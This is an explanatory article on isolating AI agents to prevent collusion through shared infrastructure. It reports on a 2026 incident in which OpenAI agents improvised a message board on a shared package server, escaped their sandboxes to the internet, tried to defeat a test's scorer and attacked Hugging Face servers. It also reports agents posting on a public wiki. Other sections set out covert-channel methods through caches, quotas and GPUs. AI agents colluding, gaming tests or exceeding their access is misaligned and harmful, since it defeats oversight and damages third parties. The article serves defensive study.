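# Isolating AI Systems to Prevent Collusion Through Shared Infrastructure

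## Why separately run AI systems may need to be isolated from each other

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools over several steps. A coding agent, for example, can read a project's files, run commands, change code and tell a developer that the job is done. Companies and teams that operate agents often run many at once. Two runs of the same model count as two agents, since each has its own task and its own record of the work so far. Isolating agents means dividing them into groups so that an agent in one group can neither affect nor observe an agent in another, except along paths the operator has chosen to provide. Engineers have separated programs this way since the first timesharing machines, which ran several people's programs on one computer. Operators have a further reason to isolate AI agents, because some agents are there to check the others.

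### What operators gain from independence

Agents write code faster than people can read it. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review then becomes a formality under time pressure. It proposes having an independent agent review the code, with people stepping in only when an agent is unsure or a change is risky. Some operators also put the same question to two agents and treat agreement as a sign that the answer is right. Both arrangements work only if the second agent can avoid making the same mistake as the first.

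How much a second checker helps depends on how often it misses the same flaws as the first. The chance that both miss a flaw is the chance that the first misses it, multiplied by the chance that the second misses it given that the first did. If each misses one flaw in ten and their failures are independent, both miss one in a hundred. If the second always misses what the first misses, the pair still misses one in ten. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) applies this result to code review and warns that a coder and a reviewer from one model family share training data and blind spots, which puts them closer to the second case than the first.

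AI systems can fail to be independent even when they aren't cooperating. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes a testing agent that reads the builder's code or rationale, adopts the builder's misreading of the task, and writes tests that confirm it. *Loop Engineering* (2026) lists the same fault among those that recur in long software projects, noting that calling an agent a "reviewer" in its prompt does not give it separate evidence. Using models from different suppliers gives only limited independence. Earlier research cited in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) found that nine AI judges from seven model families were worth roughly two independent votes. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) sets out a contract under which a second model's opinion counts as a trustworthy review only if the system can show, among other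 things, that the reviewer was independent in provider and resource pool.

### How collusion defeats a check

Agents collude when they cooperate in a way their operator did not intend, defeating a check or the purpose of the task. For example, a cashier might take money from the till and give the bookkeeper a share for signing off the count. A reviewer that shares blind spots with the system it checks may still catch a flaw, but one that has agreed to pass the flaw will not, however skilled it is. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that several methods for making AI safe, including using AI systems to oversee other AI systems, rely on the systems not cooperating.

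Agents can end up colluding without any wish to deceive. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk et al., 2024) writes an agent's objective as J = g + h, where g is the main goal, such as the return on a portfolio, and h represents the conditions on reaching it, such as not committing fraud. If collusion raises g, and h falls only when the colluders are caught, then secret collusion has the same h as honest work but a higher g, so training that rewards J will favour it. The paper also ranks honest work above open collusion, which follows only if being caught lowers h by more than colluding raises g.

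In an experiment in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026), colluding agents got simulated review boards to approve flawed code changes in 316 of 504 attempts, or 63%. Each of the 36 scenarios contained a hidden flaw, such as a password written into the code or a missing access check. The colluders were given a private motive for approval and a cover story that sounded like a reasonable engineering trade-off. In a pilot of 144 episodes, only the episodes with collusion produced a majority for approval. Because the agents were instructed to collude, the 63% measures how vulnerable such a board is to collusion, not how often agents would collude unprompted.

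Human institutions have the same weakness. The *Nist 800-171 R2 task list* reproduces a US security requirement that organisations separate duties "to reduce the risk of malevolent activity without collusion". Splitting a job between two people stops either from abusing it alone, but does little if they collude.

People disagree about whether designers can prevent such understandings between AI systems. Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* lists conditions that make collusion easier, including a small number of actors, similar histories and objectives, and free communication between any pair. Collusion is harder among many diverse actors with few channels between them. Drexler concludes that designers can readily avoid collusion, even among superintelligent question-answering systems, because the conditions that hinder it are practical and often desirable for other reasons. One objection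 is that agents that all gain by cooperating, and are cleverer than the designer, may find a way to collude that the designer did not foresee. This objection is strongest where the agents have channels the designer has overlooked. Isolation is meant to remove those channels, but it does not change the number of agents or how similar they are.

Even partial limits on information may help prevent collusion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests giving agents different, partly overlapping views of their surroundings and no shared memory, so that an agent has trouble telling whether its partner has kept their bargain.

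### Shared resources and the channels they open

A shared resource is any hardware, software service or data store that more than one agent can affect or observe. A washroom is a shared resource for two exam candidates, since either can leave something there for the other to find. Typical shared resources for agents are disks, processors, networks and caches (stores of recently used files, kept nearby to avoid fetching them again).

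The examination supplies instances of the other terms too:

- A **permitted channel** is a path the operator provides for agents to exchange information. One candidate asks about a misprint, and the invigilator reads the question and the answer out to the room.
- A **covert channel** is a path that carries information between cooperating parties although nobody provided it for that purpose. Two candidates have agreed that a dripping tap in the washroom means "B" for question 12.
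- A **side channel** is a path by which an observer learns something from a system that is not trying to send it. A candidate hears her neighbour turn to the last page and knows how far he has got.
- An **isolation domain** is a group of agents with its own resources, separated from other groups by an enforced boundary. The equivalent is a second examination room with its own washroom and a locked door between the two. A notice asking candidates not to confer would not count, because it works only on those who obey it.

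MITRE, which keeps a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines a covert channel as any path that can transfer information in a way the system's designers did not intend. The *covert channel* entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is narrower, covering "two cooperating entities" that break the security policy without exceeding their access rights. Access control, the usual means of deciding which program may open which file, does not detect this because both entities do only what they are permitted to do.

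Security engineers have long treated shared resources as a hazard. One of NIST's standard controls requires operators to "prevent unauthorized and unintended information transfer via shared system resources" (reproduced on CSF Tools' *SC-4* page). NIST includes it in the baselines for moderate- and high-impact systems. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), however, found no deliberate isolation policy in the agents it studied. Any separation was accidental, for instance when an agent ran out of room for its working text and had to summarise it.

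Agents can influence each other without exchanging a message, by changing an environment they share. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) includes this kind of interaction in its definition of a multi-agent system, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "substrate coupling". *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident at OpenAI in which supposedly confined agents built unmonitored channels through a flaw in a package manager.

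### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) is the classic account of hidden paths between programs. It describes a customer who has confidential data and calls a program, the service, to work on them, for example to compute her tax. The third party is the service's owner, a person or firm that has to be paid. The service must see the data to do its job, and the customer wants to be sure that the data go no further, but the owner must receive a copy of the bill.

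A dishonest service can encode the secret in the amount it bills. If the last three digits can vary freely, the service can choose among 1,000 amounts, which gives it about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97). That is enough to report any income below a million to the nearest thousand, and the bill still looks ordinary. Lampson estimated that strict rules on the form of bills would cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures.

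The bill was one of several leaks Lampson listed. The service might keep the data in its own memory until the owner next calls it, or write them to a file the owner can open. More subtly, it could signal through the locks that stop one program from writing a file while another is reading it. The service opens a file to make it busy and closes it to make it free, and the owner's program checks which by trying to open the same file. Three such files are enough to send a steady stream of bits without the service writing anything in them. One holds the current bit, the second signals "bit ready", and the third signals "bit received". The service could also vary how hard it works the machine, while the owner's program watches the computer slow down and speed up. That channel is noisy, but Lampson noted that suitable coding gets a message through as long as the effect is not zero.

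Lampson proposed two kinds of remedy. The first is to remove the channel by forbidding the service to call any other program, but he thought this quite impractical, since even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. The second, which he called masking, is to let the customer determine everything the service puts into the channel. If the channel is the bill, the customer calculates it herself from a published price list, and the service may refuse the job if it disagrees, much as firms do with purchase orders. If the channel is the load on the machine, the operating system would have to make the service follow a pattern the customer has specified, by slowing it down or adding unnecessary disk accesses.

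The second remedy, which is easier but weaker, is to reduce the channel's capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably, measured in bits per second or per use. If the bill above must be a multiple of 100, only ten of the 1,000 possible amounts remain, and the capacity drops from about 10 bits to a little over 3. The capacity that remains after a countermeasure is called the residual capacity. Either remedy requires someone to know that the channel exists, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

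### From keeping secrets to keeping agents independent

In Lampson's 1973 scenario, a service and its owner already cooperate against a customer, but the customer knows that the owner is the one to keep information from. With AI agents, the operator may run the programs at both ends, either program can send, and each can adapt its signals to the other. An operator with a coding agent and a reviewing agent may not know which of them, if either, would start signaling the other.

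Isolation also has a wider aim than confinement, which succeeds if no confidential data reach the owner. A reviewer may read all the code it reviews, and a message from the coder through a side channel saying "pass this one" would reveal no secret, but it would ruin the review. Operators therefore want to protect any secrets and also keep the review independent, so that the coder's actions affect the reviewer's verdict only through the material that the permitted channel carries.

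This makes small leaks more serious. A single leaked bit can determine a verdict, and *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues more generally that limiting how many bits leak does not necessarily limit the harm. Closing every channel also does not make two agents statistically independent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that two systems' decisions can also become correlated through a common cause, such as the training that two copies of a model share.

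### Six agents and nine conflicting pairs

A small software team of AI agents shows what independence requires. Coding agents C1 and C2 write code, R1 reviews C1's work, and R2 reviews C2's. The coders may send code to the reviewers through a permitted channel. Release agent D must decide independently of both coders whether to release the finished code to users. Monitor M checks the other five agents.

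Two agents that must not collude are a conflicting pair. Six agents make fifteen pairs, and nine of them conflict:

| Conflicting pairs | What collusion would defeat |
|---|---|
| C1–R1 | The review of C1's code |
| C2–R2 | The review of C2's code |
| D–C1, D–C2 | The independent decision to release |
| M–C1, M–C2, M–R1, M–R2, M–D | The monitoring of each agent |

C1 and R1 conflict even though C1 is allowed to send R1 code. The operator knows about that path and can record what passes along it. The problem is a conflicting channel, which is an unpermitted path between a conflicting pair. For example, if C1 and R1 use the same cache, C1 might fetch an obscure file just before it submits a flawed change. R1 might then request the same file and check whether it arrives at once or after a delay. A quick arrival could be the signal to approve the change. M would see only an ordinary submission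 and an ordinary approval in the record of the permitted channel.

The path may also run through a third agent. C1 and R2 do not conflict, since R2 reviews only C2's work, and R1 and R2 do not conflict either. But if C1 shares a disk with R2, and R2 shares a cache with R1, then C1 can reach its own reviewer, R1, through R2.

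## What agents have done with shared channels

In 2026, agents that OpenAI ran in separate environments found each other through shared infrastructure. In May they began leaving notes on a server meant for installing software, using it as a message board. In July hundreds of them used a later version of the board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI first disclosed the board in a talk on 5 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

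Two detailed accounts followed on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what three outside researchers found in six days on OpenAI's premises. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Nearly all their evidence dates from 7 July or later, so the history of May and June depends on OpenAI's own account.

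### Separate sandboxes, one package server

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what an agent's code can affect. Each run has its own sandbox. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company intended agents to stay isolated from one another in most training and evaluation settings. In the other settings, it gave them a collaboration tool as the permitted channel for communication.

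Many tasks required extra software. OpenAI did not want sandboxes to download it from the public internet, so it ran its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package server, which downloaded packages, kept copies and gave them to agents on request. Many runs used the same login. Wijk and colleagues understood that Artifactory is not explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate, and agents could see which packages others were installing.

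OpenAI was relying on the agents being separated from each other and from the internet. Agents reached the internet by exploiting flaws in the server, but they didn't need a flaw to reach each other. Although Rose and colleagues trace the agents' channels to a flaw in the package manager, OpenAI found that agents built the original board with the login they had been given, "without exploiting a vulnerability". A software patch doesn't stop one agent from reading what another has legitimately stored.

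### How a note became a message board

On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have a copy, so it stored a file on the server with the message "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" It thought the note would probably not work. The next day other agents, probing the server for their own reasons, began to find such notes and add more.

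The server, unlike a sandbox, was not reset for each task, so an agent could read notes left by another agent that had already finished. OpenAI later found the same sequence elsewhere in training. One agent would write something into shared infrastructure, often as a memory aid or to test the system, and another would find it, infer that other agents were present, and reply. Unlike the service and its owner in Lampson's example, these agents had not agreed on a code beforehand, but they ran on the same or similar models and could often understand very terse messages. OpenAI believes the agents picked up this habit while training with the collaboration tool, where working with other agents helps.

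By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the server, partly by using information from the board. A month later they gained administrator rights over the server, and they traded commands, results and credentials on the board.

OpenAI staff saw some of this as it happened. In late May, an internal team noticed board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an evaluation that was using the server as an improvised message board, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) includes signs like these among those the company missed or failed to act on.

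### The outage and the board's return

Late on 4 July the agents' traffic brought the server down. Responders investigating the outage found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised repositories and scripts that could run commands. They took the server offline, kept its storage as evidence, and brought a rebuilt server online early on 6 July. They also removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the flawed paths and limited the kinds of requests agents could make.

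The rebuild erased the board as a side effect. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders handling the incident did not know about the board or how much the communication mattered. They had learned of a break-in on a server from the outage, so they repaired the server.

Evaluations resumed on 7 July. The first message that OpenAI confirmed on the rebuilt server dates from 16:01 UTC on 8 July, less than three days after the server came online. Agents now wrote messages in folder names instead of files. Creating a folder required only the minimal permissions needed to install packages, so withdrawing the shared login did not stop them.

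That evening an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 started what became the main board. It had concluded that its task was impossible and had noticed other agents using the server, so it posted a request for ideas. According to Wijk and colleagues, it did not know that other agents had set up a smaller board elsewhere on the server about five hours earlier. Three hours after its first post, 53 agents had written 1,188 messages.

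The rebuild also left the model unchanged. Most of these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was in place. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind that model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply.

### From shared notes to the attack on Hugging Face

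The July agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string called a flag. Some of the tasks appear to be impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to compute the flags without attacking the programs. They did not submit them because they believed, based on the paper describing ExploitGym, that the scorer, the program that marks their answers, would also check how they had obtained the flags. They spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI's version did not include.

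The board let agents attempt things that a single agent could not. An agent normally learns nothing about the scorer because its run ends when it submits an answer, so some agents left behind scripts that would report to the board once the scorer started, to help agents still running. Others risked failing their own tasks to try something for the group. PHASEONE10841 passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that this successor issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents also adopted rules for pausing work and vetoing plans. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

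On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them. The next morning the same agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds abandoned other work to join in. By 13 July agents had run code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI's investigation emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions to the tasks, whereas Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Either way, the attack served the group's effort to cheat on a test.

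Activity fell early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the server's cache, and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, following a security alert the day before. Its responders then disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

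### What the figures count

The figures for the incident differ mainly because they measure different things. Those below are from Wijk and colleagues and cover the July runs.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Tens of thousands | Agents that OpenAI launched on ExploitGym tasks |
| About 1,200 | Agents that took part on the main board by 13 July |
| About 700 | Members of that group that joined the attack on Hugging Face |
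| About 20 million | Files and folders in the part of the cache that held the main board |
| About 1.2 million | Entries there that began with the agents' marker for messages |
| Over 70,000 | Separate messages and files that those entries made up |

The gap between 1.2 million and 70,000 comes from how agents sent files. A folder name holds little text, so they cut each file into pieces and stored each piece as a separate entry. The investigators identified 5,855 files spread over 1,048,169 entries, an average of about 179 per file.

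None of these figures covers the board of May and June, which the rebuild had wiped from the live server. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the rebuild. A count for that earlier board, however large, does not contradict the 70,000 because it covers different messages.

The July figures are also estimates. The investigators had more material than they could read, so they used AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as had about 5% of the attackers. The investigators caught several errors in the analysis and expect that others remain. OpenAI estimated that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through Artifactory. That percentage excludes some files that agents passed through outside services.

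### The wiki message board

A separate group of investigators reports a second case, in which the shared resource belonged to neither OpenAI nor a supplier. On collusion.wiki, they have published about 18,000 posts that AI agents left on public websites between May and early July 2026, mostly on a little-used German-language wiki. The agents' task involved looking up facts on the web under time limits. One agent had almost 16 minutes for its first question, followed by a long break, but only 65 seconds for a later question. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so an agent that knew its later questions in advance could prepare during the break.

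The agents could read the internet but were not supposed to write to it. They found a way to post on a wiki anyway, and used it to pool answers, ask for help and share ways to get around their restrictions. When the site's administrator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ".

The posts are public, but the investigators had to infer who ran the agents. The agents called themselves OpenAI agents. Of roughly 17,000 edits on the main wiki, 98.5% came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI uses, and OpenAI's web-reading tool usually visited a page within minutes of an edit. An outside customer running OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud could produce the same evidence. The investigators think this is unlikely because the agents used more than 3,700 names over six weeks, which would be costly for an outsider, and because OpenAI's safeguards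 for customers would probably have blocked some of what the agents tried. They also found visits from OpenAI's office network on 21 June, a day before the posts almost stopped.

This is good evidence that OpenAI's models wrote the posts, and somewhat weaker evidence that OpenAI was running them internally. OpenAI's two publications of 26 August do not mention the wiki. They confirm only that agents in training sometimes improvised channels, giving as an example an invented web address that contained the answer to one test question and a request for the answer to another. The investigators believe the wiki agents were different from the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

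### A controlled test with a private channel

Neither case had a comparison group of the same agents working without a channel. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing collusion between agents built on language models, allows a more deliberate test. Its tasks are distributed constraint optimisation problems, in which each agent picks its own action and the group's score depends on how the actions fit together. Scheduling meetings among people with different calendars is one example of such a problem.

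Such tasks have a best attainable score, which gives researchers a yardstick. Regret is the difference between that score and the one the group achieves:

regret = best attainable joint score − achieved joint score

If the best set of choices is worth 100 points and the group reaches 85, its regret is 15. Regret rises when a few agents collude in ways that benefit them but harm the group, and also when agents are bad at the task. It is therefore weak evidence of collusion unless it is compared with the regret of a group that has no reason to collude.

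In one study, most of the off-the-shelf models tested tended to collude when researchers added a secret channel between some of the agents. Yet the agents often planned collusion in their messages but did not follow through, so the joint task suffered little. The researchers call this "collusion on paper". An auditor would overestimate the harm by reading only the messages and miss the attempts by looking only at the scores.

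OpenAI's agents carried out many of their plans. They also had far more time and a strong incentive, since many believed they could not pass honestly. These differences are a reason not to assume that the rate of collusion in one setting will hold in another.

### Would removing the channel have prevented the collusion?

OpenAI's rebuild on 6 July tested a weaker measure than isolation. The company deleted the messages and narrowed access, but agents could still write where others could read, and the board returned. This shows that cleaning a shared store is no substitute for separating it, but it is little evidence of what would have happened if each agent had had its own server.

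Separate servers would probably have prevented much of the coordination on Artifactory. No other agent would have read the note of 12 May. One agent's discovery of the Hugging Face credentials would not have reached hundreds of others, and the scripts that reported on the scorer would have had nowhere to send their reports. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

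An operator in OpenAI's position would have needed to block internet access as well as separate the servers, because agents that got online had other places to meet. Some exchanged files through Hugging Face datasets, and the wiki agents met entirely on a public site. In May the board came first and helped agents reach the internet two weeks later, but in July agents reached an outside website at 00:06 on the 8th, about 16 hours before the first confirmed message on the rebuilt server.

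Isolation would not have stopped agents from cheating alone, either. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a program it could only query. The agent, acting on its own, broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. Impossible tasks and very large budgets gave agents a motive to keep looking for shortcuts. Participation in the board rose with the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed, though some agents read the board and declined to take part. In a later test, the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products cut agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that the channel was one cause among several, although the test did not measure collusion.

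The incident also differs from a coder winning over its reviewer, because OpenAI's agents were not checking one another and mostly had the same goal. Their cooperation spoiled a measurement of how well each could do alone. A reviewer with its own instructions might ignore a coder's note, as some agents ignored the board. But in both cases, agents on ordinary infrastructure can discover a shared store, work out its use and agree on conventions within hours, without anyone telling them to.

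### The isolation changes OpenAI announced

OpenAI took its first measures on 20 July. It cut off all outbound network access from the affected research environment, required every run there to use a stronger type of sandbox, and blocked Artifactory, which it later removed from that environment.

The longer-term plan that OpenAI set out in August has several parts:

- High-risk or untrusted code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, which restrict its access to the host computer.
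- Two independent layers control the network, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster, and neither a run nor a compromised service should be able to alter its own boundary.
- High-risk runs may not reach the internet either directly or through another service. Where a task requires web content, they may use a service that supplies cached copies.
- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that runs can still reach.
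- OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to test the boundaries regularly.

OpenAI is also adding unauthorised coordination between agents or runs to the signs that staff must escalate. The events of late May and 27 June had shown that this sign was missing.

Most of these measures concern an agent's path to the internet or to OpenAI's internal systems, and the plan is less specific about the path from one agent to another. Isolating a supporting service could mean giving each run its own copy or putting a stronger wall around a copy that all runs still share. The service that supplies cached web pages raises the same question. On the smaller July board, agents left messages by requesting web pages with made-up names, which Artifactory cached where other agents could see them. Any cache that records one agent's requests and shows them to another could carry messages too.

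## The channels that shared infrastructure opens

A package server is a convenient message board because any agent that can install software can write to it and read from it. Separately run agents usually share much more. They may wait in the same queues, draw on the same request quota, send prompts to the same model server and run on the same chips. Each of these lets one agent affect what another observes, though channels closer to the hardware are harder to use.

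Engineers sort covert channels by what the sender changes. In a storage channel the sender changes stored state, such as the name of a folder, while in a timing channel the sender changes how long something takes. Alam and Sethi (2015), in *Detection of Information leakage in cloud*, cite an older theorem that a covert channel can exist only if the sender can change something the receiver can see, or change when it is updated relative to the receiver's observations. Even then the channel may not work, because noise may obscure the signal.

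Some channels, such as a network link, work only while both agents are running. An operator can close these by never scheduling the two agents together, but one agent could still leave a note on a shared disk for the other to read later.

The last column of the table gives the highest level of evidence reached for each layer. At the first level, researchers have shown that a channel exists, meaning that one program's activity changes something another program can observe. At the second, they have written programs that send messages through the channel or extract information from it. At the third, an AI agent has used the channel without anyone telling it to.

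| Layer | What the sender changes | What the receiver observes | Type | Must both run at once? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writable stores | Files, names, records, notes | The content | Storage | No | Unprompted use by agents |
| Quotas | What is left of a shared allowance | The balance, or a refusal | Storage | No, until the quota resets | Existence |
| Locks and queues | Whether a resource is busy | A refusal or a delay | Storage or timing | Yes | Human-written programs |
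| Prompt cache | Which prompt openings the server holds | Delay before a reply starts | Timing | No, while the entry lasts | Human-written programs |
| Processor caches | Which data sit close to the processor | Time to fetch data | Timing | In practice, yes | Human-written programs |
| Graphics processors and interconnects | Load on shared circuits | Time for its own work, or power drawn | Mostly timing | In practice, yes | Human-written programs |

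### Writable stores

On a writable store, the sender leaves a message by changing a file, a folder name or a database record, and the receiver can read it at any time before somebody deletes it. Agents used such stores unprompted in 2026, most visibly OpenAI's package server and the public wikis. Bits per second are a poor measure of these channels, which are limited by how fast the store accepts writes. OpenAI's agents moved whole files even through folder names.

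An agent may be able to leave a mark without write permission, because ordinary use leaves traces. A download count, a time of last access or the order of rows in a table can each hold a few bits.

Agent memory consists of the notes an agent keeps from one task to the next. If several agents share a memory, the surrounding software may insert one agent's note into another's prompt, so the second agent doesn't have to look for it. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes production systems in which agents track their progress in a shared state. It also warns of conversation histories that collect credentials from one agent, query results from another and document contents from a third.

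A shared data store can compromise a check even if no agent intends to signal. In the six-agent team, C1 might record in a shared progress file that a change is trivial and fully tested, and R1 would read this before opening the code. The 2026 incidents did not centre on databases or agent memories, but the agents involved had the skills to write to one.

### Queues, quotas and locks

Agents that never touch the same data can still affect each other through the resources they share. Suppose C1 and R1 share an allowance of 1,000 model requests an hour. If C1 uses up the allowance, R1's next request fails, so R1 learns something about C1. The allowance stays used up until the hour ends, so C1 can stop before R1 checks. A lock can also carry a signal, but only while the sender holds it, as in Lampson's example of a program that signals by opening and closing files. A queue is a timing channel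 because it delays the receiver's request instead of refusing it.

Lampson's other example, signalling through the load on the machine, also works between virtual machines. Alam and Sethi tested a version in which the high and low load levels are about 20% apart so that the receiver does not confuse them.

A channel through a shared driver is much faster. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) studied NVIDIA's Grace Hopper, which joins an ordinary processor to a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. All programs on the machine share the driver, the software that manages the GPU. When a program on the GPU keeps using data from the main memory, the driver moves those data into the GPU's own memory. The sender gives the driver work, and the receiver times how long its own data take to move. The researchers sent 8,100 bits per second this way with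 a 4% error rate.

Moving the data also requires a lock that ordinary memory operations use, so the delays revealed something about a tenant's programs on the main processor even when that tenant ran nothing on the GPU.

Delay can also do harm without carrying a message. Automated checks on an agent's output often need GPU time, and *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* notes that operators give these checks a time limit so that they cannot delay a response indefinitely. An agent that puts a heavy load on the same GPU could in principle make a check exceed its time limit. The operator's software would then either block the output or let it through.

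All the signalling in these studies came from programs that people wrote. OpenAI's agents overloaded the package server in July, which shows that agents can affect a shared queue, but nothing suggests that they meant the outage as a signal.

### The key-value cache and the prompt cache

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each of its attention layers, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. The key helps determine how relevant the token is to later ones, and the value is what later tokens take from it. The model also computes a query for each token and compares it with the keys of that token and all earlier ones. The result for token i is a weighted sum of values:

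output for token i = aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + … + aᵢᵢvᵢ

The weights a add up to 1, and each weight is larger when the query matches the key better. The sum stops at token i, so later tokens don't affect the keys and values of earlier ones. Two prompts that open with the same 2,000 tokens therefore produce the same keys and values for those tokens.

A server can compute these numbers once and store them in a key-value cache. Within a single reply, the cache saves the model from reprocessing the whole text for each new token. Prompt caching also keeps the entries for later requests that start the same way. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a server that has processed "The quick brown fox jumps". The server can reuse part of that work for "The quick brown fox runs", but none of it for "A quick brown fox jumps", because the first word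 differs. Real caches need a longer match than the one in this example.

A cached opening makes the reply start sooner, so the response time can reveal that somebody has recently used the same opening. Two colluding agents could agree on an opening in advance. The sender either submits it or does not, and the receiver later submits it and times the first token of the reply. This is a timing channel because the receiver observes only a delay, but the sender need not still be active when the receiver measures it. The receiver's own request also puts the opening in the cache, which erases the signal, so each agreed opening can carry only one bit until the server discards the entry.

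The difference in time can be large. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) reports measurements of Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, served with vLLM on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. When prompts shared their first 2,119 tokens with a cached prompt, the first token of the reply arrived in 22% of the usual time. With 1,447 shared tokens, it took 37%. The signal depends on how much work the cache saves, so a short shared opening produces a much weaker signal. The paper also warns that if the supposedly uncached prompts in such a test come from the cache too, the two times look alike and the tester wrongly concludes that there is no channel.

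On commercial services, the network and other customers add noise to response times. Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account submitted prompts of 5,000 random letters, and another submitted prompts with the same first 95%. The researchers compared 250 response times for these matching prompts with 250 for fresh prompts, and claimed a cache only if the difference had less than a one in 100 million chance of arising without one. They found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache between unrelated customers. Timing from the customer's side separated cached from fresh prompts with an average precision of 0.71 to 0.90, where guessing would give about 0.5, so a single reading is unreliable, though repeating the measurement helps.

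At least five providers made changes after the researchers notified them, and some of these ended cache sharing between organisations. Ending it protects customers from each other but does little for an operator whose agents all belong to one organisation. Even a separate cache for each user does not separate C1 from R1 if both run under the operator's account.

The agents would also need to control how a prompt begins. Operators usually put their own instructions first, so if C1 and R1 have different instructions, their prompts diverge almost at once and share little of the cache. An agent that can call a model as a tool may avoid this problem by choosing the whole prompt. Gu and colleagues' audit shows that human-written programs can pass information between accounts this way, but it does not show agents doing so.

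Some systems deliberately pass key-value caches between agents, which makes the cache a permitted channel whose contents nobody can read. In *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026), specialist agents sent a coordinator a short written statement along with their full cache, about 279 MB per question. This gave exact answers to 34% of 65 questions, compared with 23% when the agents exchanged only text. An attacker with full knowledge of the coordinator could alter the caches of dishonest specialists to cut exact answers from 32% to 8% without triggering a check for unusually large values. A verifier that read only the written statements also missed these changes. A cryptographic seal caught all 295 caches that the researchers altered in transit, but a dishonest specialist can put a valid seal on a harmful cache.

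### Processor caches

An ordinary processor keeps recently used data in small, fast memories called caches. A program that times its access to certain data can often tell whether another program has just used that data or pushed it out of the cache by using other data. To send a message deliberately, a program would choose which data to use. The studies of language models are about side channels, in which a model's normal operation reveals information about it.

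Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Said*, eavesdropped on language models that people run on their own computers. These models first look up each token in a large table, and in common local set-ups the main processor does this even if the rest of the model runs on a GPU. A spy program that opens the same model file shares one copy of the table in memory with the model. By timing its own reads of each row, the program can detect which tokens the model has just looked up. The model also looks up each token it generates, so the program can follow the reply as well as the prompt.

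The researchers used other language models to clean up the noisy record. The reconstructed replies differed from the originals by an average edit distance of 5.2%, roughly the share of the text that would need correcting. The figure for prompts was higher, at 17.3%, because the model processes many prompt tokens at once, so the spy loses their order. The attack fails if the spy cannot share the model file's memory, or if the table lookup happens on the GPU.

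*Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov et al., 2026) describes an attack that doesn't need a shared table. It targets the last step, in which the software turns each token number back into text. The spy program shares only the code for this step, which operating systems normally keep as one copy for all programs. It uses that shared code to detect when a conversion is happening, then measures which parts of the processor's smallest cache the conversion disturbed. The researchers recovered accurate meanings from several kinds of output and demonstrated the attack on OpenClaw, an agent that people run locally. The spy program had to run on the same physical core as the model's software and learn the cache patterns beforehand by sending the model prompts.

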